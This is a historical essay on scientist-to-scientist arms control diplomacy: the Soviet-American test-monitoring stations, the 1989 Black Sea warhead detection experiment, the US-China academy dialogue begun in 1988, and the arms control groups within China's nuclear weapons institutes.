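Velikhov gave three accounts of how he got permission. In 1989 he wrote that he had let the Americans begin a week early because he was sure the government would agree. He told von Hippel that Gorbachev had suggested calling the project off after hard-liners in the Politburo, the party's top body, objected. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." In 1997 he said Gorbachev had made no final decision and had left him more or less free to go ahead. In all three accounts, the Americans started work before the leadership had approved. This suggests that Soviet scientists did more than carry out instructions, although Velikhov probably could not have taken such a risk without Gorbachev's friendship.

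The project annoyed the Pentagon. An aide to Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary, later explained that verification had been such a "showstopper" that the administration had made hardly any other public arguments against a test ban. Soviet scientists waited about two years for permission to make measurements in Nevada. The project was more welcome in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviets continued their own moratorium.

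The vote did not produce a law, and Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not force an end to American tests until 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the case for new warheads was much weaker. The seismologists had helped remove an objection to a test ban, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to bring one about.

Soviet policy on inspection changed sooner. The December 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles allowed on-site inspections of a kind that Soviet governments had resisted for decades. Von Hippel argues that the stations had already shown that Gorbachev would accept monitoring on Soviet soil. That seems right, but Gorbachev had been open to the idea before any American group signed up, so the stations did not change his mind. They let him try monitoring at little risk and gave Americans a reason to think he meant it.

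### A warhead in the Black Sea

The second experiment grew out of a mistake. The Soviets wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation, to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. Valeri Barsukov, who directed the Academy's geochemistry institute, told Velikhov that he could detect a warhead from kilometers away. Velikhov passed this on without checking it, and in December 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could find nuclear weapons on ships without on-board inspections.

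Sagdeev thought Barsukov's idea was nonsense and proposed a joint study with the federation. He assigned Oleg Prilutsky and Stanislav Rodionov, physicists at his institute, to work with Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland and other Americans. At a workshop in Florida in February 1988, the Soviet scientists shared a paper that found no technical basis for what Gorbachev had said.

Cochran then proposed trying the methods on a real warhead. Gorbachev agreed, over the objections of Yuli Khariton, head of the laboratory that had designed the first Soviet bomb. On July 5, 1989, off Yalta, four teams tried to detect the warhead of a cruise missile in a launch tube on the deck of the cruiser *Slava*.

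| Team | Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Defense Council | Germanium crystal, 150 cubic centimeters, for gamma rays | On the launch tube, above the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Institute of Physics of the Earth | Gamma-ray detector with somewhat poorer resolution | On the launch tube | Detected gamma rays |
| Academy's geochemistry institute | Sodium iodide counters, 0.25 square meters | On a ship passing alongside | Did not detect the warhead |
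| Kurchatov Institute | Helium-3 neutron counters, 2.5 square meters | On a helicopter | Detected neutrons from up to 70 meters away |

The American detector identified radioactive isotopes by their gamma rays, which each isotope emits at its own set of energies. The rays passed through about 8 centimeters of steel to reach the detector's crystal. The spectrum had peaks for uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the isotopes that explode in a bomb. It had very little signal from uranium-238, which meant that the uranium was highly enriched. A trace of uranium-232 showed that some of the uranium had been in a reactor. Fetter recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that the Soviets set a five-minute limit. The report he and von Hippel published that year gives a total of about 20 minutes.

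Measuring the warhead's spectrum was an impractical way to inspect ships because the spectrum revealed too much and an inspector had to sit on the launch tube. Khariton had feared that American weapon designers could work out the warhead's design from the spectrum, and designers at the Livermore laboratory did find a design that matched it fairly well.

The Kurchatov method was less intrusive. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons, which pass easily through steel, and the helicopter's counters detected the missile far above background at 30 meters. At 70 meters the signal was about one neutron per second. The signal falls with the square of the distance, so at one kilometer the same counters would detect roughly one neutron every three and a half minutes, even if the air absorbed none. Barsukov's claim of detection at kilometers therefore could not be right. Gorbachev's announcement did have some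 basis, since Kurchatov physicists later told von Hippel that they had already flown the detector past American warships and showed him pictures of sailors waving at the helicopter.

The experiment showed that inspectors could find a nuclear missile in an unshielded tube on deck. It did not address missiles deep inside a ship, and a navy that wanted to cheat could add shielding, though Velikhov thought this would cost billions of dollars. The US Navy opposed any inspection of its ships. The Soviets wanted a treaty limit on these missiles, but START left them out. Instead, the two governments made a separate political commitment to have no more than 880 each, with an annual exchange of numbers but no verification.

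### The charge of propaganda

Supporters of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative thought that the Soviet Union was using Western scientists to stop it. The American Defense Preparedness Association's *Strategic Defense Initiative Fact Book* (1986) reprinted a US government report on the Soviet "propaganda campaign" against the program. *The Soviet political campaign against the U. S. Strategic Defense Initiative*, a dissertation, argues that Moscow wanted Americans to give up missile defense voluntarily. The Committee of Soviet Scientists fits that description well, since it published studies against the program and sent its chairman to Washington. Podvig (2013), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also writes that diplomacy and propaganda were the most visible part of the Soviet response.

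The Americans involved worried about this from the start. In Tbilisi in 1983, the foreign minister's son, Anatoly Gromyko, arrived with television cameras. This made Stone nervous, and he had von Hippel ask Velikhov to send them away. Von Hippel also suspected Kokoshin at first of reporting on Velikhov to the intelligence services.

In January 1984 von Hippel told the federation's members that it would be wrong to dismiss the committee as "simply another Soviet propaganda vehicle." He thought its leaders were serious about reaching agreements and about telling the Soviet public how terrible a nuclear war would be. He conceded that because the Soviet Union had no magazine like *Aviation Week*, joint discussions dwelt on American weapons, which lent some support to the Soviet claim that Moscow only reacted to Washington.

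By 1989 he could point to cases in which the Soviet scientists had contradicted their government. One was the paper on warhead detection. Another came in May 1988, when Sagdeev signed a joint proposal to ban nuclear reactors in orbit. The Soviet engineers who built such reactors attacked the proposal through the state news agency, then went to New Mexico to offer them for sale. These are good examples, but Gorbachev had made disagreement much safer by 1988, so they are weak evidence that the scientists would have contradicted their government in 1983.

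The plans for a joint journal, begun in 1984, are better evidence of whom the committee was working for in its early years. The Soviet scientists asked that the American editors have a veto over any article the Soviets submitted, because they did not want their own government to press them into publishing propaganda. They did not ask for a veto of their own. On missile defense, however, the committee's honest opinion matched the government's interest, so its writings on that subject cannot show whom it was working for.

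### What outlasted the Soviet Union

The journal, *Science & Global Security*, took five years to arrange. Sagdeev had suggested it to an American publisher that was already translating Soviet science, and the first issue appeared in October 1989. Harold Feiveson of Princeton edited it for more than 20 years, and Prilutsky and Rodionov translated it into Russian. The editorial board included Velikhov, who by then ran the Kurchatov Institute, and a physicist from Livermore (Physics and Society, 1989). Analysts in both countries now had somewhere to publish detailed technical work on arms control, including the results from the Black Sea.

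A more ambitious venture, an international foundation in Moscow, did badly. Velikhov opened it in 1988 with American start-up money, having been impressed by how fast American foundations paid for the seismic stations. Von Hippel and Kurokawa recount that the American board members resigned after a couple of years because Velikhov would not remove a deputy director they believed was corrupt.

The committee was losing its leaders to other work. Velikhov had joined the party's Central Committee and the new parliament, and Sagdeev was busy trying to reform the Academy. In 1989 the committee received a charter for a small research institute with 17 full-time staff, and von Hippel wondered whether junior professionals could replace what he called "high-level and talented amateurs." That September the committee held an eight-day school with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which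 trained many of the country's best physicists. The students included 24 Soviet physicists, nine American postdocs and two graduate students from Beijing. The MacArthur Foundation told the Soviet students they could apply for its fellowships, and several American universities offered to host them.

By 1991 the Moscow institute had a Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, directed by the physicist Anatoli Diakov. Velikhov had wanted to train a new generation, and the center gave young physicists a place to work on arms control full time. It survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, though Russian officials later put it under pressure.

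## The dialogue between US and Chinese weapons scientists that began in 1988

The US academy's committee had been meeting Soviet scientists for six years when its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, went to Beijing in May 1988 to look for a Chinese partner. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. It had rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and commits every other member to do without them. By the end of 1996, China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Panofsky and his colleague Richard Garwin thought their talks had helped.

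### How Panofsky got a hearing

Chinese leaders wanted Panofsky's help with particle physics long before they would discuss weapons with him. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 had left Chinese science a decade or more behind, so visits by prominent American physicists were valuable. Panofsky, who had run the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, became the Chinese government's official adviser on the Beijing Electron-Positron Collider. The Chinese invited him to join Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, at an accelerator groundbreaking in Beijing, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Wang argues that American physicists deliberately used their prestige to bring up arms control. Panofsky had tried this in 1976 at a banquet with Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist who had attended Pugwash conferences, but no regular meetings followed.

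Panofsky also gained an ally through the collider. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist at Columbia University who had shared the 1957 Nobel Prize, recommended him for the advisory post. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent Lee and several other students to the United States to learn how to build atomic bombs. American secrecy rules made that impossible, so they studied physics. One of them was Zhu Guangya, who earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan, returned to China in 1950, and later organized its bomb project. In 1988, when Zhu was at COSTIND, he and Lee were still close friends.

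### The meeting in May 1988

The presidents of the two countries' academies of sciences arranged a meeting for May 23. When Panofsky saw the list of invited scientists a few days earlier, he called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary, because several of them worked directly on nuclear weapons. About thirty people came, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb; Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of its nuclear tests; and Hu Side, a leader of IAPCM, the Beijing institute that does theoretical work on warheads. The only American besides Panofsky was Oren Schlein, an undergraduate studying in Nanjing, who took notes. Zhu's name was at the top of the list of invited scientists, but he stayed away.

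Panofsky told his hosts that Paul Doty's group had helped persuade the Soviets that offense and defense were connected. He said the Soviets had then dropped their view that only offensive weapons needed limits and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The minutes of Doty's 1967 meeting in Moscow do not support this account, since the Americans had moved toward the Soviet position on that point. Panofsky was honest, but he seems to have remembered the talks as more persuasive than they were, and his later claims about China may have the same flaw.

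The Chinese scientists asked how a private committee could do this work and who paid for it. They pointed out that China had no organization that could support such research. One of them said that if the Chinese accepted government money they would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky accepted from the beginning that his partners would be working for the state. He replied that he knew the two sides were not in the same position, but he thought informal talks were still worth having because each side could brief its government afterwards.

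In the discussion, Panofsky criticized American nuclear doctrine for driving up the number of weapons, and said that cutting the arsenal to a quarter of its size would not change much. Chinese speakers explained their government's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its position that the superpowers had to make deep cuts before China would join any agreement, but none of them directly questioned Chinese policy.

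The scientists disagreed more freely about technical matters. He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the bomb, said that Japan might build nuclear weapons. Panofsky answered that he distrusted any country that wanted to reprocess spent reactor fuel, since reprocessing yields plutonium and makes little economic sense. He Zuoxiu believed he had found an easy way to reprocess fuel with an accelerator, and suspected that Panofsky was partly protecting the market for American fuel.

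One participant told the Americans that day that China would prefer a "quota" test ban, which would allow each nuclear state a fixed number of tests, to a ban on all tests or on tests above a certain size. China wanted to keep checking that its weapons worked. When Panofsky mentioned the idea to the US ambassador, Winston Lord, and his staff, he found that they had never heard of it.

### Lee's lunch with Zhu

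The meeting ended without a commitment. Zhou Guangzhao, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former weapons physicist, chaired it and called for more discussions, either occasional or regular. He had no power to approve them, but Zhu could get that approval.

Lee had already been trying to bring Zhu in, as Wang recounts in a later article titled with Lee's Chinese name, *李政道* (王 2025). During the lunch break on May 23, Lee found Zhu's assistant, Zou Yunhua, and stood next to her while she phoned to ask whether Zhu could come that afternoon. Zhu's secretary said he was busy. Lee told her to pass on an invitation to a meal and said Zhu would certainly come.

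Zhu came to lunch the next day. Panofsky worried that he was going over Zhou Guangzhao's head, but he used most of the meal to describe his committee and its members. Zhu said that setting up a similar group in China involved some "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best. A few days later Lee had Zhu and several Chinese disarmament specialists to dinner at his home in Beijing, and in late June he wrote to ask whether the two sides would meet in October.

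Zhu had his own reasons to be interested in the dialogue. In 1963 he had written a report for Premier Zhou Enlai entitled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam," in which he argued that the Limited Test Ban Treaty let the superpowers continue the underground tests they still needed while banning the atmospheric tests China needed to get started. In 1986, under international pressure, Deng ended Chinese atmospheric testing, overruling the weapons program's leaders. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that foreign politics could change their work suddenly. They also expected the United States, which was close to the limits of weapon design, to push for a ban on all tests. Talking to well-connected Americans was a good way to learn of such changes early. Wang thinks this was probably part of Zhu's motive, though Zhu may also have wanted arms control for its own sake.

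### October 1988 and the nightly reports

Panofsky returned in October with a delegation that included Garwin, former Air Force chief of staff Lew Allen, and former Livermore laboratory director Michael May. Before leaving, they spent a day in Washington that included meetings with State Department officials. Lord warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with formal papers to leave little room for discussion.

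This time there were six Chinese participants and an interpreter. He Zuoxiu, Hu Side, Zou Yunhua and Liu Huaqiu, a defense analyst, had attended in May. The newcomers were Du Xiangwan, Hu's deputy, and Huang Zuwei, a missile specialist from the aerospace ministry. They were generally younger than the eminent bomb designers at the first meeting, and Wang thinks Zhu picked them because he wanted to make arms control a profession in China.

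May opened with a talk on weapons in space. In their replies, Du and Huang supported limits even more strongly than he did, but they wanted the superpowers to do most of the limiting. In his trip report, May called the Chinese proposals "fairly idealistic" and complained mildly that nobody was ready to put numbers on them. He was not surprised, because in his experience getting to numbers usually took several meetings.

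Hu Side made the most technical argument, about a ban on tests above a certain size. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion in the first stage, called the primary, sets off the second stage. Hu said that the main difficulty is getting the primary right, and that it usually yields less than 10 kilotons. A country could therefore keep testing primaries under a 10-kiloton limit, and could still do useful experiments under a 1-kiloton limit. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their tests to one to three a year.

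Zhu did not attend these sessions either, but he supervised them. Hu recalled in 2012 that after Zhu got his clearance from the Central Military Commission, he told his colleagues to do the talking. They reported to him every night, and he suggested what questions to ask and what opinions to express. Panofsky knew nothing about this. At the closing banquet, he briefly described the talks to Zhu and noticed that Zhu did not seem interested in the details, but Zhu told him that the discussions should continue with more Chinese participants, including some social scientists.

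The reports mean that the Americans cannot have been hearing purely personal views. Several Chinese participants, for example, told them privately that Beijing had softened its official condition for joining arms control talks, which was that the superpowers first make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This might have been an indiscretion or a message that Zhu wanted them to take home. But Panofsky wanted his arguments to reach the Chinese government, and the reports took them to a senior weapons official within hours. His committee also briefed the US government, though the Americans did not take instructions each morning on what to say.

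### After Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. The US academy's exchanges with China stopped for a while, and a meeting planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently never took place.

Lee tried to restart the talks by writing to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had led the nuclear weapons program in its early years, and asking him to let Zhu take part as a formal member of the Chinese side. Wang's earlier chapter presents this letter as a follow-up to the 1988 lunch, but the Chinese article by 王 dates it to October 19, 1989, when its purpose was different. Lee wrote that China was in a difficult position abroad and that he wanted to help. He argued that, with the West shunning China, a visit by Panofsky was a rare opportunity and might change the minds of other leading American scientists. He was thus presenting the arms control talks partly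 as a way out of China's isolation. Panofsky apparently did not make the trip that year, but on April 24, 1990, the Chinese government formally approved continuing consultations between the two countries' scientists "through unofficial channels." Wang thinks Lee's letter may have helped.

That September Zhu held a meeting at COSTIND to expand its arms control staff. He also helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics and begin training students in it. The Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control formed in 1991 under Zhu. COSTIND sponsored the group at first, and the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament later took over.

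The group's members were all state employees, which may be why Zhu declined to seek foreign foundation money. As a result, the group could not be forced to close when Ford and MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work, though Zhu probably did not intend this advantage. But the group also had no income that would have let it study a question its sponsors disliked.

The dialogue resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California. Zhu led the Chinese delegation, on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He told the meeting that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated" and that all nuclear powers should gradually promise not to use them first. His statement was very close to official Chinese policy, but it impressed the Americans because he had spent his career building such weapons.

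### The dialogue since 1992

The two groups met again in Beijing in 1992 and then began meeting regularly. Song Jiashu, a nuclear physicist and former student of Zhu's, took over the Chinese group in 1994. Hu Side led it from 2000 to 2016, and Tian Dongfeng has led it since. On the American side, Panofsky stepped down in 1993. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* lists the committee's present chair as Persis Drell, a physicist who once directed Panofsky's old laboratory. Her deputy is Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the 2010 arms treaty with Russia.

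Garwin wrote in 2014 that the meetings took place without publicity or open reports. One exception is a glossary of nuclear terms that the two sides published in 2008. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the Chinese talks as still in progress, with one set on nuclear arms control involving "the nuclear weapons establishment" and another on cyber security involving military institutes, but it gives no meeting dates. Wang reports that the dialogue continued under the committee's later chairs, but he gives no dates for meetings after the one in Beijing in 1992.

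More is public about a parallel series of talks that the Pentagon paid for. According to CGSR, a research center at the Livermore laboratory, one defense agency spent about $5 million on them over 15 years. The agency stopped funding them in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and China had failed to agree to official talks. The meetings resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* describes the Shanghai meeting as the only semi-official one since the pandemic to deal with nuclear weapons in detail. If that is right, the academy's dialogue did not discuss nuclear weapons in detail in those years. The academy's committee may also have met and kept quiet about it, as it usually does.

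In Shanghai, Hu Side, by then retired from the Scientists' Group, led the Chinese side of 17 members and some younger scientists and analysts. The Chinese insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars, over initial American objections. In July 2024 China suspended official arms control talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, among other things. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, reports that a summary of the Chinese experts' opinions went to senior officials after the Shanghai meeting, and he thinks these opinions very likely contributed to the decision. One long-time participant told Kulacki's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he had "lost heart." If Kulacki is right, unofficial talks can influence a government in ways that make an agreement less likely.

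### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. Chinese scientists had wanted to keep the right to use peaceful nuclear explosions for jobs such as large-scale excavation. When Panofsky's committee went over the costs and benefits with them, the Americans argued that both superpowers had tried this and failed. Panofsky believed the argument had probably helped persuade Beijing to drop its objection to banning such explosions, and so to join the treaty.

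The treaty does not ban peaceful explosions by the five recognized nuclear powers, so China could have joined without giving them up, and it did not give them up in 1992. Its diplomats were still asking for an exemption at the test ban negotiations in the spring of 1996. He Zuoxiu, one of the scientists Panofsky had argued with, did turn against peaceful explosions, but he insisted that this was because of the pollution they would cause and had nothing to do with Panofsky.

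The dates also weaken Panofsky's claim. When China announced in August 1991 that it had decided in principle to join, the committee had held only one formal meeting with Chinese scientists, nearly three years earlier, and the Irvine meeting was still two months away. France's announcement in June 1991 that it would join seems a much better explanation, because French membership would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside the treaty at a time when it was trying to recover from Tiananmen.

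Joining also did little at first to change China's behavior. Siegfried Hecker writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) that in 1994, when he directed the Los Alamos laboratory, Chinese export controls were still weak and some nuclear assistance to Iran and Pakistan continued. The Foreign Service Journal credits American diplomats with eventually convincing China to embrace nonproliferation.

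### Signing the test ban

In 2014 Garwin listed China's signature of the other treaty, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, among the dialogue's important achievements. This is more plausible, since the two sides had discussed test bans from the first day and the Chinese participants had real authority on the subject. However, those participants were also helping China to test faster.

In 1986, two years before they met Panofsky, Zhu and other weapons scientists persuaded the government to speed up its underground tests in case the United States proposed a complete ban. When that proposal came in 1992, they persuaded the government to start a second accelerated series. Wang writes that the tests served to perfect a neutron bomb and to make some new warheads smaller and ready for use, and that Zhu and his colleagues drew on their knowledge of arms control abroad when they advised the government.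 They may have learned some of this from the academy's committee, but the talks probably made little difference to the testing schedule, because the scientists had anticipated a ban before the dialogue began and American debates about testing were public.

When Hecker visited Beijing in March 1994, Du Xiangwan told him that China would certainly sign a test ban, but only after a few more tests. In October, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the headquarters of CAEP, the organization that designs China's warheads. Its scientists told them that the time left before the ban was crucial. That same week, CAEP carried out a test at the Lop Nur site in western China without telling the visitors. Hecker learned of it later. He cites a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who counts seven Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996. According to Zhang, the October test demonstrated key principles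 of a new generation of warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile.

In *Learning Versus Adaptation*, a 1996 article on Chinese arms control policy, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished adaptation from learning. A government adapts when it responds to new circumstances by changing what it does but keeps the same goals and ideas about what makes it secure. It learns when those ideas change. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of the changes in China's policy up to then. The test series fits his view well, because a government that had come to think new warheads were pointless would not have hurried to finish them.

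There is some evidence that Zhu, at least, learned something. Zhu, who wrote "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", coauthored a 1992 paper which argued that new weapons usually start another round of the arms race, and that honest technical studies could show leaders when a weapon was not worth developing. That same year, he helped persuade the government to speed up its tests. He may have believed that China needed a small modern arsenal and that no country, including China, needed more. If so, he had learned something about arms races without changing his mind about what China needed.

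Signing the test ban treaty put China at a disadvantage. China had carried out fewer than 50 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and a ban would make that gap in experience permanent. In his 2008 book *Social States*, Johnston argued that Chinese leaders accepted this largely because they cared about their country's image and did not want to be blamed for blocking a treaty that most of the world supported. This explanation does not require American physicists to have persuaded anyone.

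The talks had a clearer effect on who worked on arms control in China. Huang Zuwei, the missile specialist at the October 1988 meeting, later helped start arms control studies among the country's aerospace experts. Hu Side became head of CAEP in 1994 and led it during China's last nuclear test, on July 29, 1996. The government announced a moratorium a few hours later and signed the treaty that September.

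## Arms control groups inside China's nuclear weapons institutes and their work with US laboratories

Scientists at the institutes that designed China's warheads helped the Chinese diplomats who negotiated the test ban in Geneva. Hu Side organized many of these scientists, first as director of IAPCM and from 1994 as head of its parent, CAEP. He also wanted them to work with American weapons laboratories, and they did for about four years in the 1990s, but on a much narrower range of subjects than he or his American partners had hoped.

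### The groups and what they studied

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative got China's leaders interested in arms control in the mid-1980s. In *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control*, Hsu (1999) writes that the leaders feared an arms race that would hold back economic growth and an American missile defense that would make China's small arsenal a weaker deterrent. Hsu was an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American weapons laboratories, and took part in the joint program. Some of his information came from private conversations with Chinese colleagues.

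In 1988 Hu founded an arms control seminar in Beijing with help from ISODARCO, an Italian school that runs courses on disarmament and conflict. The seminar met every other year, hosted by IAPCM and a think tank of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence, so foreign speakers could expect weapon designers and intelligence analysts in the audience. It was still running in October 2014, when ISODARCO (2014) listed participants from IAPCM, CAEP, Stanford and the MacArthur Foundation for a meeting in Hangzhou.

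IAPCM also set up a Program for Science and National Security Studies to promote research and build ties with other organizations in China and abroad. Hsu dates it to 1989. Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001), a short biography of a physicist who helped run the program, gives 1988 and calls it the first group of Chinese scientists working on arms control. Both dates precede Zhu Guangya's push in 1990 to train students in arms control physics. Li Bin entered CAEP's graduate school in 1990, studied how to limit laser weapons for missile defense, and had his doctorate in physics by 1993.

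CAEP started a program on verification technology in 1995, and IAPCM created an Arms Control Physics Division in January 1997. Li directed the division, which had a research staff of eight. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, most of them at IAPCM. CAEP later added a Center for Strategic Studies, which Hu also led. Sun Xiangli, who was a master's student at IAPCM when Hecker first visited in 1994, now directs the center's arms control research. The center published her book on Chinese nuclear strategy.

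Hu remained a regular at unofficial talks. Pacific Forum CSIS's *The Seventh China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2013) lists him first among the Chinese participants in January 2013, ahead of several army colonels and think tank analysts.

The researchers worked mainly for the government. They studied deterrence, treaty wording and verification, and COSTIND's Arms Control Office coordinated the work. General Qian Shaojun, a nuclear engineer who had commanded the Lop Nur test site, ran that office. IAPCM scientists gave technical advice to the test ban delegation, which was probably the high point of their official role. In 1997, three institutes competed for the next jobs. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's tests, got the job of helping to verify the ban. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, got the control of nuclear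 material. CAEP was left with warhead reductions and dismantlement, on which China has never entered negotiations.

### Sharing an institute with weapon designers

Hsu thought the arms control researchers in the nuclear weapons institutes were the only people in China with a solid grasp of both the strategy and the technology of nuclear arms control. Those at IAPCM could consult colleagues who designed warheads. Think tanks and universities had people who could write about deterrence, but few who could judge whether a proposed inspection would work or what it might reveal about a warhead.

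The institutes also had political influence. In the 1980s, the government put them under a ministry that was turning to civilian nuclear power. They decided that the ministry was diverting part of their budget and moved back under COSTIND. Few Chinese research organizations could choose their own superiors. In 1997, a CAEP representative told American visitors that on critical weapons technology "the government has to listen to us."

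But working for a weapons institute limited what the researchers could do. Their job was to make sure China understood what it was negotiating, and Hsu warns against assuming that they advocated arms control. They also doubted that China could get any agreement adopted without American support, citing Beijing's failure to obtain an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Secrecy between Chinese organizations was another problem. Many experts on the military side wanted to study a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, but they had little access to the production plants, which a civilian corporation ran. An American or Soviet specialist might have got around this by reading open journals or asking a friend in another institute. Chinese specialists also had to rely on personal contacts, and their institutes had no regular way to exchange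 such information.

The arms control groups' budgets also depended on the weapons program, and Hsu feared that they would suffer if the military gave nuclear weapons a lower priority. In 1998 the government dissolved COSTIND and moved its arms control staff to a new military department that managed all weapons and equipment. Hsu hoped this would bring the military's scattered experts together, but he saw that they would have to survive among officers with more conservative views.

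### Yang Fujia's contacts

Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had been cultivating Hu Side's American partners since the 1970s. In 1960 Qian Sanqiang, one of the founders of China's bomb program, tried to recruit Yang, but Fudan was reluctant to let him go. Qian later nominated Yang for a fellowship in Copenhagen, where in 1964 Yang was in the same research group as Ray Nix, an American who went on to work at Los Alamos. In July 1978 Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation and gave a talk on using a proton beam to analyze the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword.

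The Americans knew Yang as an academic, but he also had close friends among the leaders of the weapons program and was involved in a nuclear test in 1984. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes that people in the West understood these ties better only after a Chinese magazine published an obituary of Yang in 2022.

In January 1979, Harold Agnew, who was director of Los Alamos at the time of Yang's first visit, went to a banquet in Washington for a Chinese delegation. A physicist he knew as K. C. Wang asked about his interests. Agnew said "defense science," and Wang replied that this was nice. Agnew did not know that Wang, whose Chinese name was Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew then received an invitation to China through Yang.

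Agnew made two trips, which Hecker does not clearly distinguish. In 1980, after leaving Los Alamos to run the company General Atomics, Agnew gave a talk at Fudan. Yang asked him to come again, and Agnew said he would if he could see the Lop Nur test site. Hecker describes the test site visit as though it happened in the same period, but later dates it to 1982, as does Los Alamos National Laboratory.

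Hecker's details of the visit come from the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (2007). Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which Los Alamos analyzed. His hosts asked for help with the electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The US Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted, since a lock on a Chinese warhead would make Americans safer too.

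In June 1988, a month after Panofsky's first arms control meeting in Beijing, Yang brought five CAEP scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the hydrogen bomb designer, who had attended the Beijing meeting. Hecker hosted the visit, and Yang's obituary included a photograph of the six visitors, although Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes Yang as traveling alone that month. It also reports that Danny Stillman of Los Alamos was glad to see Yang, because he had found that asking a knowledgeable visitor direct questions was often the best way to gather intelligence.

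Stillman, by then the laboratory's head of intelligence, was able to ask many more questions in June 1990, when Yang arranged for five Americans to visit Lop Nur. The trip had been planned for the previous year, before the crackdown in Tiananmen Square. John Hopkins, who had run the Los Alamos weapons program, led the party with his wife Adele, a chemist. The other three worked in intelligence: Stillman, the Los Alamos analyst Terry Hawkins, and an official from the Department of Energy. They also saw several other CAEP sites, including its institute at Mianyang in Sichuan province.

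Pan writes that American visitors gathered information about the rock and the depth of the tunnels that later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

China's reasons for allowing this are less clear. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapons scientists. He thinks the weapons program was following Deng Xiaoping's policy of opening to the outside world to learn from it. China may also have wanted the Americans to see that its weapons worked, since a small arsenal won't deter an adversary who doubts that it works. Either way, both sides were using the visits to gather information years before anyone called them cooperation.

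### Approval in 1994

In February 1994 Yang brought General Qian, Hu Side and others to Los Alamos and the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker first went to China the next month. He had seen how poorly Russia was guarding its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse and wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy he found lax or nonexistent security practices.

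Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper proposing cooperation and took it to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, who supported it. In late July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, sent a letter of approval. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programs, begins the story with this letter in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Hecker objects that "it wasn't quite that simple," because scientists at the laboratories had been building the relationship for more than a decade. Those contacts made a program possible, but the laboratories needed Einhorn's letter to start one.

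In a fax that May, Yang advised Hecker that he could deal directly with Hu Side and CAEP if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through COSTIND if he came as an official. Yang added, "no mixing." He then handed the relationship over to Hu and withdrew.

When Hecker visited Mianyang that October, he learned that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and joint projects with scientific institutions and companies without permission from his superiors, as long as they complied with Chinese law and involved no foreign government officials. Keeping officials out would therefore give Hu much more freedom.

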